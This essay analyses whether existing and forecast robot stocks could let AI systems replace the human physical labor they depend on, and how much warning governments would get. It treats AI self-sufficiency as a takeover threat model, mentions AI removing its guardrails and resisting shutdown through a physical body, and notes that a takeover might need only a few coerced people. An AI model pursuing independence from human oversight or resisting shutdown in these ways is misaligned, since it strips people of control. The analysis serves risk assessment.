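| Quickly, but with little benefit | Warehouse carriers and connected robot vacuum cleaners | Their bodies can do almost nothing new |

These times apply only if a good enough model already exists and its developer wants to support the robot. They also exclude any delay while customers decide whether to trust the model.

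In the simple model of robot labor, a software advance raised the supply from 22,500 human-equivalents to 225,000. If only a tenth of the robots could take the new software within weeks, the supply would at first almost double, to 42,750. Most of the tenfold increase would arrive over years, as technicians upgraded the other robots, and some of it would never arrive. The share of robots that can be upgraded within weeks should grow as factories replace old arms with ones that have open controllers and built-in vision, so the same advance would cause a bigger initial jump in 2030 than in 2026.

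## Counting the robots that could be commanded

In the simple model of robot labor, the number of controllable robots is N × A, where N is the number of working robots and A is the share of them that somebody can command over a network. Nobody publishes this number. Industry bodies and market researchers count the robots that manufacturers sell or factories operate, and a few estimate how many do useful work.

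### Why counting robots at work can mislead

If software is what holds robots back, deployed autonomy, meaning paid, routine work that robots do without a person steering them, stays low until the software improves. Tracking it would therefore reveal the jump only after it had begun.

In 2025, for example, makers produced more than 20,000 humanoids, but only about 10% went into real-world applications, mostly small trials, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Counting only the humanoids at work would have given about 2,000 at most, and fewer still that worked without human operators, although there were ten times as many for better software to use.

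N × A doesn't depend on the quality of the software, so in principle an observer could measure it years before the software arrives. It limits how large a jump could be, but it can't be used to predict whether or when one will come.

Deployed autonomy would be a better guide if companies added AI to existing automation gradually, as Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, expects in McKinsey's article. The number of robots at work would then rise for years, and people could track the increase as it happened.

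A more serious objection is that a raw count of controllable robots greatly overstates the danger. Most of the world's robots are vacuum cleaners, and most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. The count is useful only if it excludes robots that can't reach the work or can't handle objects.

### Factory and service robots

The best figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China.

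The stock of robots in use grew by 9%, or about 410,000, although factories installed over 600,000, so roughly 190,000 older robots must have gone out of use. Adding up every robot ever sold would include all such retired machines.

IFR's public figures for service robots cover only sales. Makers sold almost 250,000 professional robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Robots that guide visitors or clean floors make up much of the rest. Makers also sold 8,400 surgical robots and about 34.2 million consumer robots.

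These sales figures are hard to convert into a count of robots in use. IFR surveyed 238 suppliers, doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. For example, a 37% rise to 34.2 million consumer robots implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, IFR's report from the year before, gave close to 20 million for 2024.

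Other types of robot are missing from these totals or hard to pick out. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that makers produced about 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. The wheeled-robot figure is close to IFR's figure for consumer sales.

### Why counts of humanoids disagree

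Estimates for 2025 run from 7,000 humanoids to more than 20,000.

Much of the difference arises because IFR's figure of 7,000 covers only robots taller than 140 cm, while other counts include smaller ones. Small humanoids sell well. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of them were full-size.

The IFR also excludes humanoids for consumers and armed forces. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the IFR's definition requires a robot to look human-like and be able to operate autonomously in places designed for people. Legs aren't required, so a torso with two arms on a wheeled base can qualify.

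Researchers also count different events. Interact Analysis counts robots produced, the market research firm IDC counts shipments, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts installations. All About Industries warns that some figures may include orders for delivery in later years, while others may miss deliveries. Figures attributed to the same firm can also differ. All About Industries cites the research firm Omdia for 4,200 shipments by the Chinese maker Unitree in 2025, while *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites Omdia for more than 5,000.

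| Source of the count | Period | Humanoids | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | about 7,000 | Sales of full-size robots for professional and industrial use |
| Omdia | 2025 | over 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | about 16,000 | Installations |
| IDC | 2025 | about 18,000 | Shipments |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | over 20,000 | Production |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | about 19,100 | Shipments |
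| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Shipments |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | Shipments |

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ mostly in how many robots they attribute to smaller makers. TechNode reports the lowest total, which TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* attributes to the research firm Smart Analytics Global. That total includes about 4,800 robots from makers other than AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint Research's (2026) total includes about 5,300, and IDC's includes more than 11,000, according to Koetsier's (2026) *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

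A Chinese industry committee gives a far higher figure, claiming that China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoids in those six months (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The committee may be using a broader definition or counting orders as shipments. Its report also presents the figure as proof of the industry's success, so the three market researchers' estimates are probably more reliable.

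Counterpoint's shipment counts give a rough idea of the installed base, though none of these figures measures it. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to over 38,000. Adding the 16,000 from 2025, fewer than 2,000 from 2024 and two more months at the third-quarter rate gives an estimated 67,000 delivered by the start of December 2026, but nobody has published how many of them still work.

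### Why people buy robots before the software is ready

Factory arms already pay for themselves, mainly in high-volume, repetitive jobs, as Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*. Four-legged robots sell for inspection and security, where a machine that can walk and carry a camera is already useful. The cheapest costs about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière.

Humanoids are different because few buyers need them for productive work. Some buy them because the software isn't ready. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate data for improving AI models. These purchases increase the number of robots and may also speed up development of the software that could control them.

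Entertainment is another large market. A dancing robot can follow a script and doesn't need to be able to do household chores. According to Counterpoint Research, companies in China widely rent out AgiBot's small X2 for performances. More than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data production. IDC's figures, reported by Koetsier, use slightly different categories but are similar, with 69% going to labs, classrooms, stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

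Smart Analytics Global disagrees, and attributes more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Some of the difference may come from the definition of commercial use, which could include renting out dancing robots. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5%, for a combined total of about 4,000 robots in six months.

Government support adds demand that the robots' abilities alone wouldn't create. Interact Analysis considers it the main reason China's production expanded so fast in 2025. According to Chan, Morgan Stanley found that many of that year's Chinese orders, which totaled more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), came from state-owned enterprises. Some of these robots were for power plants and data centers, where AI systems most need human hands, but the orders don't show that the robots can do any of the maintenance there.

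Most humanoids that do productive work have narrow jobs. Tuddenham's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* describes Digit, a robot from the American company Agility that moves totes, loads carts and feeds machines for about $30 an hour. The Chinese company UBTECH sells its Walker S2 for about $180,000 or leases it for $5,000 a month. Such robots contribute more to an overhang than most dancing robots, because a machine that has two working arms but only carries totes has a lot of unused physical ability.

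### What limits the size of the stock

Few people will keep paying for robots they can't use. Some of the experts Chan quotes say Chinese makers can already build more humanoids than customers want. The startup Matrix Robotics, for example, had about 1,000 orders and had made only a few hundred robots, but said it could deliver 5,000 within the year. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and its government warned of a bubble.

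Industrial customers are cautious too. Carmakers are among the main early adopters, but Bieller says their trials involve single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. The research institute MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. Interact Analysis doesn't expect large-scale commercial adoption until after 2032.

The cost of a large idle stock would be hard to justify. IDC's figures imply that customers spent about $740 million on humanoids in the first half of 2026, at an average of just under $30,000 each. A million at that price would cost about $30 billion, or roughly 20 years of spending at the same rate. Prices are falling and sales are growing, but research and entertainment don't need a million humanoids. Buyers would have to want most of them for work the robots could already do, or as a bet on better software.

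This limit is weakest for the least versatile robots, such as factory arms and vacuum cleaners, which accumulate in the millions because they are already worth what they cost. Humanoids could do a wider range of work, but only tens of thousands of them exist.

The limit could loosen before software is good enough for skilled work. Suppose better software raises S, the share of tasks that it can do, from 0.05 to 0.1, and companies respond by buying ten times as many humanoids. If the robots' bodies could do half of the tasks, the gap between body and software narrows from 0.45 to 0.4 for each robot, but the total overhang becomes almost nine times as large because there are ten times as many robots. Gradual progress could therefore build up the stock of robots that a later advance suddenly puts to use. People would also see robot sales grow for some years.

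### Who could command them

There are four ways to gain command of a robot over a network. Its maker may be able to send it instructions or new software, its owner can use the normal controls, an AI system can operate it after the maker or owner grants access, and an intruder can break in. The same robot may be open to several of these, so adding up the totals for each would count some robots more than once.

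**Makers.** A few companies hold much of this power over humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026 according to Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, or just over half according to IDC. Counterpoint puts the top five makers' share at 86%. Unitree also has about 40% of the market for four-legged robots, according to Denain and Rivière. AgiBot and Unitree are both Chinese, so the Chinese government could probably compel them to use whatever access they have.

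Industrial arms are concentrated among a few makers too, but those makers have less control over their robots. According to Activant Capital, more than a million FANUC robots have been installed, which would be about a fifth of the world's stock if they all still worked. But FANUC couldn't update all of them, because many factory robots are offline or have old controllers.

Most owners of humanoids have only a few, so it is hard for any one of them to command many. Amazon is the main exception among robot owners, with a million warehouse robots. Leasing can also concentrate control. Counterpoint Research expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain leased humanoids in China, and such a platform might be able to command robots at hundreds of customers' sites.

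**AI systems given access.** An AI system can command a robot through the owner's existing connection if it is given access. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, software from NVIDIA researchers that puts real robots through the same loop of autonomous experiments that AI agents already use on computers. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, cites a company building agents that control robots and a test of GPT-6 Astra on robotic manipulation. Robots used for research and data collection are natural candidates for such access because software or remote operators already control them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that AI systems with access to their own hardware might remove their guardrails, and that a physical body might make an AI system harder to shut off.

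Security researchers have published flaws in commercial robots, and some of these flaws could let an outsider take control. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) points out that makers would need remote access to troubleshoot robots in people's homes, and that attackers might exploit this access to act physically inside the house. An intruder who broke into a maker's update system could reach thousands of robots.

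### From millions of robots to tens of thousands

The table starts with robots in working order, then removes those that nobody can command over a network, those that can't move around and those that can't handle objects. Only the figure of 5 million industrial robots comes directly from published statistics. All the percentages are rough estimates because no survey gives them. The humanoid figures are for early December 2026 and the others are for the end of 2025.

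| Type of robot | Working robots | Share with network access | Mobile? | Share able to handle objects | Robots left after all filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | 5 million | 20% (estimate) | No | 50% (estimate) | 0 |
| Transport robots | 1.4 million (estimate) | 95% (estimate) | Yes | 1% (estimate) | 13,000 (estimate) |
| Other professional service robots | 440,000 (estimate) | 80% (estimate) | Mostly | 1% (estimate) | 4,000 (estimate) |
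| Consumer robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 90 million (estimate) | 60% (estimate) | Yes | Almost none (estimate) | Almost none (estimate) |
| Four-legged robots | 140,000 (estimate) | 80% (estimate) | Yes | 2% (estimate) | 2,000 (estimate) |
| Drones | 28 million (estimate) | 10% (estimate) | Yes | Almost none (estimate) | Almost none (estimate) |
| Humanoids | 53,000 (estimate) | 90% (estimate) | Yes | 40% (estimate) | 19,000 (estimate) |

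The estimates for professional service robots are based on a five-year lifespan and steady sales growth at the 2025 rate. The transport figure also includes Amazon's million robots, which probably don't appear in sales statistics because Amazon builds its own. The consumer figure is about four years of sales, and the drone figure is about two years of production. The figure for four-legged robots comes from projecting recent production growth backwards. The humanoid figure is based on the assumption that 80% of the 67,000 delivered still work.

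About 60 million robots pass the network-access test, and roughly nine in ten of those are consumer robots. Only about 40,000 pass every test. The objection to raw counts is right, because counting all controllable robots would overstate the number of potentially useful mobile bodies more than a thousandfold.

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The share of humanoids that can handle objects is especially uncertain. Many small humanoids are used for performances or teaching and may have no useful hands, while those used to collect data on manual work need them. If the share were 20% instead of 40%, the total would fall to about 30,000. The share of transport robots with arms could change the total more. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the total would rise to about 90,000.

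Excluding every industrial arm from the count may also be too strict. By the table's shares, about 500,000 arms have network access and can handle objects, though they are fixed in place. Binder argues that a sufficiently capable AI could greatly expand what such arms do with little change to the arms, because it could plan each job and deal with exceptions as they arise. Conveyors and wheeled robots could bring work to the arms, which might then help make spare parts or more robots once someone had added any missing cameras and tools.

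No single actor commands all 40,000 robots. AgiBot had produced 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If the table's shares apply to them, AgiBot, the world's largest humanoid maker, could command about 6,000 that still work and can handle objects (estimate).

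## How many robots would replace the human labor that AI needs

Whether 40,000 mobile robots with usable hands are enough depends on the work they would have to take over. Keeping some data centers running for a few months takes far less labor than making new chips indefinitely.

### Three thresholds

The first threshold is keeping existing data centers and their power supply running for a time, without making new chips. The second is sustaining the whole chain that makes chips, power equipment and robots, which Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires. The third is replacing physical labor across the economy. AI systems could survive without reaching the third threshold, but people would keep some bargaining power until it was reached.

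Data centers employ fairly few people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) counts 501,000 workers in American data centers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. Many of these workers probably never touch a server. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs. At 100 jobs each, the roughly 1,500 American facilities in the Brookings dataset would employ about 150,000 people.

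Supplying electricity takes many more workers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024. Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* reports that 22.6 million of these are in generating, moving and storing electricity. Over half of all energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician or line worker. These jobs are mostly manual, and the agency considers today's AI poorly suited to replacing them.

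Neither source separates the work done for AI. If AI used 2% of the world's electricity and needed 2% of the electricity workers, it would depend on about 450,000 of them, roughly half in technical jobs. Adding data-center technicians worldwide gives perhaps 500,000 manual workers for the first threshold (estimate). The true number could be several times higher, because a crew that repairs a power line can't repair only the data center's share of it. It could also be temporarily lower, because an AI system could leave failed chips in place and postpone inspections.

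There is no good figure for the second threshold. Official statistics sort workers by industry, so they don't show how many miners or truck drivers ultimately serve AI. In a debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people and wishes somebody would map the whole chain. Binder found that about a third of the labor in an economy built only to reproduce itself requires movement and dexterity. If the same share applies to AI's workforce and the total is 30 million, the manual part would be about 10 million human-equivalents.

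An AI population could manage with fewer robots if it accepted lower output. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an industry "adequate" without people when machines can keep it producing anything at all. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in chip production might mean making a thousandth as many chips as today. But that would take more than a thousandth of the robots needed for today's output, because even a tiny output requires every kind of mine, factory and repair crew.

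The third threshold has better statistics, at least for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, excluding the self-employed and most farm workers. A companion table, *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), puts 22.3% of those jobs, or about 35 million, in transport and moving materials, production, construction and mining, and installation and repair. Adding cooks, cleaners, groundskeepers and the farm workers included in the count would raise the total to about 53 million.

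UN News (2026) reports a forecast of 186 million unemployed people worldwide in 2026, or 4.9% of the labor force, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. If the narrower American share held everywhere, 800 million of them would do physical jobs. The real number is probably well over a billion, because poorer countries have more farm and manual work.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

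Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Even after someone builds a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Delivery robots and robotaxis, which Lee has covered as a journalist, spread more slowly than their early performance suggested.

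Part of the disagreement is about whether software or hardware limits robots. Cotra argues that if the limit is software, the remaining question is how many robots AI needs, since robot production is already growing. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but doubts that anyone is making the right product yet, partly because robot hands are so much worse than human ones. The moderator, Clara Collier, suggests that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar. Lee thinks human hands might still have an advantage because they can heal, unlike manufactured parts.

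Cotra responds that very capable AI systems might not need conventional robots. They might instead direct laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. If they came sooner, the number of humanoids would matter much less.

Lee also objects that today's robot bodies need too much repair. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will never pay for itself. If each robot needed ten hours of repair a week, a million robots would need 250,000 full-time repairers. Unless robots did the repairs themselves, their owners would still depend on people.

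Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would still need once robots do most of the physical work. Cotra imagines an AI civilization with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who handle the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more people, possibly tens or hundreds of millions, because the odd jobs are scattered over the world's mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. Lee also expects companies to prefer a specialized robot that does 95–99% of a job, with a person to load and repair it, because this will usually cost less than a humanoid that can do everything.

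That is a strong argument about what companies will buy, but a weaker one about what robots could do. Companies choose people because they are cheaper, but an AI system trying to stop depending on people might pay much more for a machine that could do the last 1%.

Workers also have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind only the machines and textbooks, restarting the world's chip factories might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge, since demand for AI chips already strains the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Cotra adds that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that replacing workers would make a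 chip factory run much faster, and suspects that its routine tasks are already automated.

Cotra's first reply works only if automation happens before people disappear or stop cooperating. The second doesn't have this limit, but trial and error in a chip factory uses up wafers and machine time, and an AI system cut off from suppliers would have a limited amount of both.

Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the rate of humanoid production and how much human work remains in chip factories and power plants. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, Cotra would expect AI to become self-sufficient later. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics progressed fast but there were still few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people will remain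 essential. A rapid rise in humanoid numbers, even with mediocre hands, would be a sign that Lee was wrong, since people could redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

By those tests, the evidence from 2026 partly supports both Cotra and Lee. Counterpoint counted more than twice as many humanoids shipped in the first nine months of the year as in all of 2025, which favors Cotra. But most humanoids still go to research, data collection and entertainment, and some of those in factory trials overheated within hours, much as Lee would expect.

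### The last few tasks

Suppose people still have to do a share h of the work, and robots can do any amount of the rest. If the workforce stays the same size and everyone moves to the tasks that robots can't do, output can grow to at most 1/h times its present level. If h is one tenth, the limit is ten times today's output.

The same share determines how many people AI systems would still need. The last column below shows this number if output stays at today's level and the whole chain now employs 30 million people.

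| Work left to people | Highest output with the same workforce | People still needed at today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times today's | 3 million |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 100 times | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 3,000 |

The middle column matters for forecasts of economic growth. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last 5% of tasks by the time production had grown twentyfold. Even reaching the tenfold limit would also take enough robots to do nine times as much work as the entire present workforce.

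The last column measures AI's dependence on people, and it falls slowly. If robots did 99% of the work, AI systems would still need 300,000 people. Cotra thinks the danger changes once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a takeover might then need only a small group of coerced or willing people. By this arithmetic, reaching that point requires at least about 99.99% automation.

The table also assumes that people can spend all their time on the leftover tasks. In practice, they would have to be near the work. If the chain had 20,000 sites and each needed five people to cover every hour of the week, the chain would need 100,000 people, no matter how little work they had.

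### Unskilled workers directed by AI

The people who do the last tasks might not need expertise. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more factories and robots. Finally, production moves to microscopic machines, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

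In the first stage, manual workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch the work and give advice in real time. It could also coordinate large projects and adjust the plans as work progressed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output might rise about tenfold, because individual workers would produce twice as much, better organization would triple the output of firms, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

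These are rough guesses. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but some of the best firms may have better machines or products that are easier to make. An earpiece also can't give a beginner a welder's manual skill.

Who can do the work matters more to AI's dependence on humans than the exact multiple. If AI supplies the knowledge, a power company's line crew can no longer stop the work by refusing, because untrained people could replace them. Lee agrees that such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, but hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This stage could also come quickly, since billions of human bodies already exist and only the AI has to improve. The physical-labor bottleneck would weaken because AI systems would no longer need any particular people, but they would still need many people to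 cooperate.

### The stock of robots in 2030

The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments to rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, according to Gulf Daily News. If shipments grow by about 70% each year, makers will ship about 1.1 million humanoids over the five years. If each robot lasts three years, about 970,000 of those will still work at the end of 2030. If shipments instead rise by the same number each year, the five-year total would be 1.4 million.

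The labor model converts this stock into human-equivalents. In a generous case, all 1.1 million robots work, somebody can command 90% of them, each supplies 0.75 human-equivalents on the tasks it can do, and better software lets them do half of the tasks. They would then supply about 370,000 human-equivalents. In a cautious case, 80% work, only 40% have useful hands, each supplies 0.3, and the other assumptions stay the same. The total then falls to about 48,000. Under the same range of assumptions about speed and tasks, today's 40,000 robots would supply 6,000 to 15,000.

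The table compares the 2030 figures with the three thresholds. The number of robots needed is based on the assumption that robots can do every task and that each equals 0.75 or 0.3 human-equivalents. All the figures are estimates.

| Threshold | Manual work to replace, in human-equivalents | Robots needed | Share that humanoids could supply in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data centers and their power | 500,000 | 0.7–1.7 million | 10–74% |
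| The whole chain for chips and robots | 10 million | 13–33 million | 0.5–4% |
| Physical labor across the economy | 1 billion or more | 1.3–3.3 billion or more | less than 0.04% |

By 2030, then, there might be enough humanoids to do much of the work at the first threshold, especially for a limited time. But they still couldn't do half of the tasks, and some of those, such as repairs in tight spaces, can't wait. The robots would also have to be at the data centers and substations already.

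A single site needs far fewer robots. If a large data center has 300 permanent workers, 1,000 robots could match their labor even at 0.3 human-equivalents each, and AgiBot could perhaps already command 6,000 suitable humanoids. The site can't run on robot labor today because the robots can't do the repairs and aren't there, and because it depends on a power system that other people maintain.

Industrial arms change these figures less than you might expect from their number. If the stock of 5 million keeps growing by 9% a year, it will reach about 7.7 million in 2030, but arms bolted to a factory floor can't maintain a data center. They could help with the second threshold, where about half of the manual work is in factories. If each of the roughly 500,000 arms that have network access and can handle objects supplied one human-equivalent, they would do about 5% of the chain's manual work.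 However, most arms are already in use, and switching one from welding cars to assembling robots adds labor to the chain only if nobody in the chain needed the cars.

### How fast factories could build the rest

Binder agrees that the machines needed to automate production don't exist yet, and expects building them to take several years even after AI can do all cognitive work. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from the same series, models this build-out. It starts with today's American economy and assumes that robots and AI can replace all human labor from the first day. It then calculates how quickly industry could shift from consumer goods to machinery, metals and power while people's consumption stays the same.

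In the model, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year. If all equipment runs day and night, there are hundreds of millions by the eighth. Robots aren't the main constraint, because at $30,000 each they are a small part of the total investment. Energy output grows more slowly, doubling in about four years at normal working hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock and new plants are built instantly. With realistic construction times, doubling takes about four years even when everything runs around the clock.

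The model assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry, so a real economy would probably take longer to get started. But it could start from a better position if companies had built many robots before the software was ready.

Estimates based on historical and engineering evidence are similar for the first few years. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand becomes almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million a year is plausible. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building capacity. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 months.

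The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any. That matches the shipment forecast for 2030, so meeting the forecast wouldn't require an unprecedented expansion of the supply chain. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, so the robots best suited to repair would be the hardest to produce in large numbers.

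Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* suggests faster growth, with converted car factories potentially bringing production to a billion robots within five years, though it could also take much longer. A commenter objects that the bottleneck is usually the flow of materials and rarely the factory. Denain and Rivière's study of parts supports that objection, and their figures are a better guide to the first three years.

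Forethought estimates that robots able to build more robots could at first double in number about once a year. It reached this estimate in two ways, by comparing the value a factory produces in a year with the value of its equipment and by estimating how soon a humanoid could earn back its cost. At one doubling a year, 1.1 million robots would become 33 million in about five years and a billion in about ten. Better technology would shorten the later doublings, but the estimate applies only if robots can already do all the work involved, including the last few tasks.

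### An overhang now and in the 2030s

If the missing software arrived today, the immediate gain would be small, because even the generous estimate for existing robots is about 15,000 human-equivalents. The advance would create the demand that Denain and Rivière describe, but AI systems would still depend on people for the years it took to build more robots, and people would do much of that building.

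If the same advance came in 2030, robots could do the work of a few hundred thousand people, enough to matter for keeping data centers running but not for making chips. If shipments kept growing by 70% a year after that, the total number of humanoids would pass 13 million in 2035 and 33 million in 2037, without subtracting retired robots. Only then would the number of humanoids be comparable to the amount of manual work in the whole chain.

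Buyers are unlikely to pay for that many humanoids unless the robots already do a lot of useful work, in which case a sudden advance would add less per robot. Suppose that 17 million humanoids existed at the end of 2035, with bodies capable of half of the tasks and software capable of 30%. At 90% commandable and 0.75 human-equivalents each, they would already supply about 3.4 million human-equivalents. Software that could do every task the bodies allow would add 2.3 million more, about six times the 370,000 in the generous case for 2030. The total of 5.7 million would equal more than half of the manual work in the chain, but people would still have to do the half of the tasks that the robots couldn't, however many robots there were.

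## How much warning time an overhang would remove

Warning time is the time between a signal that observers could act on and when robots can replace the human labor in question. People would get more warning time if the software came before the robots than if the robots came first.

### Software first or robots first

If the software comes first, few suitable robots will exist, and factories will have to build them. Nobody could hide the buildup, because companies would order gears and motors by the million, convert car plants and hire tens of thousands of workers. Forethought notes that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Governments could use the years of building to pass laws, and power companies could decide which jobs to reserve for people.

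If factories build the robots during the years before software makes them very useful, only the software advance and its rollout will still have to happen.

The table compares the two cases, using the forecast that about 1.1 million humanoids will ship from 2026 to 2030. Keeping existing data centers and their power running would take roughly a million robots, if they could do every task. Year 0 is modeled on the end of 2025, when makers had delivered about 18,000 humanoids. The assumptions are that all the robots keep working, that somebody can command 90% of them, and that a tenth of those do autonomous work until the software arrives. The least realistic assumption is that owners then put all of them to work by the end of that year.

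| End of year | Robots that somebody can command | Robots at work if the software comes at the start of year 1 | Robots at work if the software comes at the start of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 580,000 | 580,000 | 58,000 |
| 5 | 1,030,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,030,000 |

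In both cases, about a million robots are at work at the end of year 5. That is five years after the software advance if the software came first, but only one year after it if the robots came first, so the overhang removes four years of warning. Makers may be able to update recent humanoids within weeks, in which case the overhang would remove nearly all five years.

Five years is probably too long for the software-first case, because the advance itself would make companies want robots. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, factories are making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year three years after the advance. At that pace, the total number of humanoids would pass a million an estimated two to three years after the advance, and an overhang would remove only one to three years of warning. Forethought estimates that robots able to build robots could double in number once a year. At that rate, the roughly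 78,000 humanoids delivered by the end of year 1 in the table would take almost four years to grow to a million.

### What an observer would see

Suppose a government decides to act once 100,000 humanoids are doing paid work on their own. If the software comes first, the number passes 100,000 about halfway through year 2, which leaves three and a half years before it reaches a million. If the robots come first, the number stays below 60,000 for four years, and the government gets less than a year of warning.

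Suppose instead that the government counts every humanoid that somebody can command. The count passes 100,000 in year 2 in both cases. If the robots come first, that is two and a half years before the software exists. If the software comes first, robot sales rise in response to it, so they give no advance warning. At the factory pace in Denain and Rivière's scenario, the time from 100,000 robots to a million would also fall to between two and three years. An overhang therefore gives a government less warning if it counts working robots, but more if it tracks robot sales.

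The disadvantage of watching sales is false alarms. If the missing software had a 10% chance of arriving each year, it would arrive within three years of the alarm only 27% of the time. By current forecasts, the number of humanoids that somebody can command will pass 100,000 in 2027, when most of them will probably still be performing, teaching or collecting data. A government that took expensive precautions then might struggle to justify them in 2030, and find it even harder to get people to listen to the next alarm.

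Sales can also rise for reasons that have little to do with labor. Between April and September 2026, the market research firm IDC raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000 humanoids a year. This was partly because makers had started selling small, cheap humanoids online as companions and teaching aids for children, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Each of these counts as one shipment, the same as a robot that can load a machine.

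Factory and warehouse purchases of robots with usable arms would be a better signal. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoids on wheels will be the fastest-growing type, at about 120% a year, and that shipments for manufacturing will more than triple in 2026, though from a very low base.

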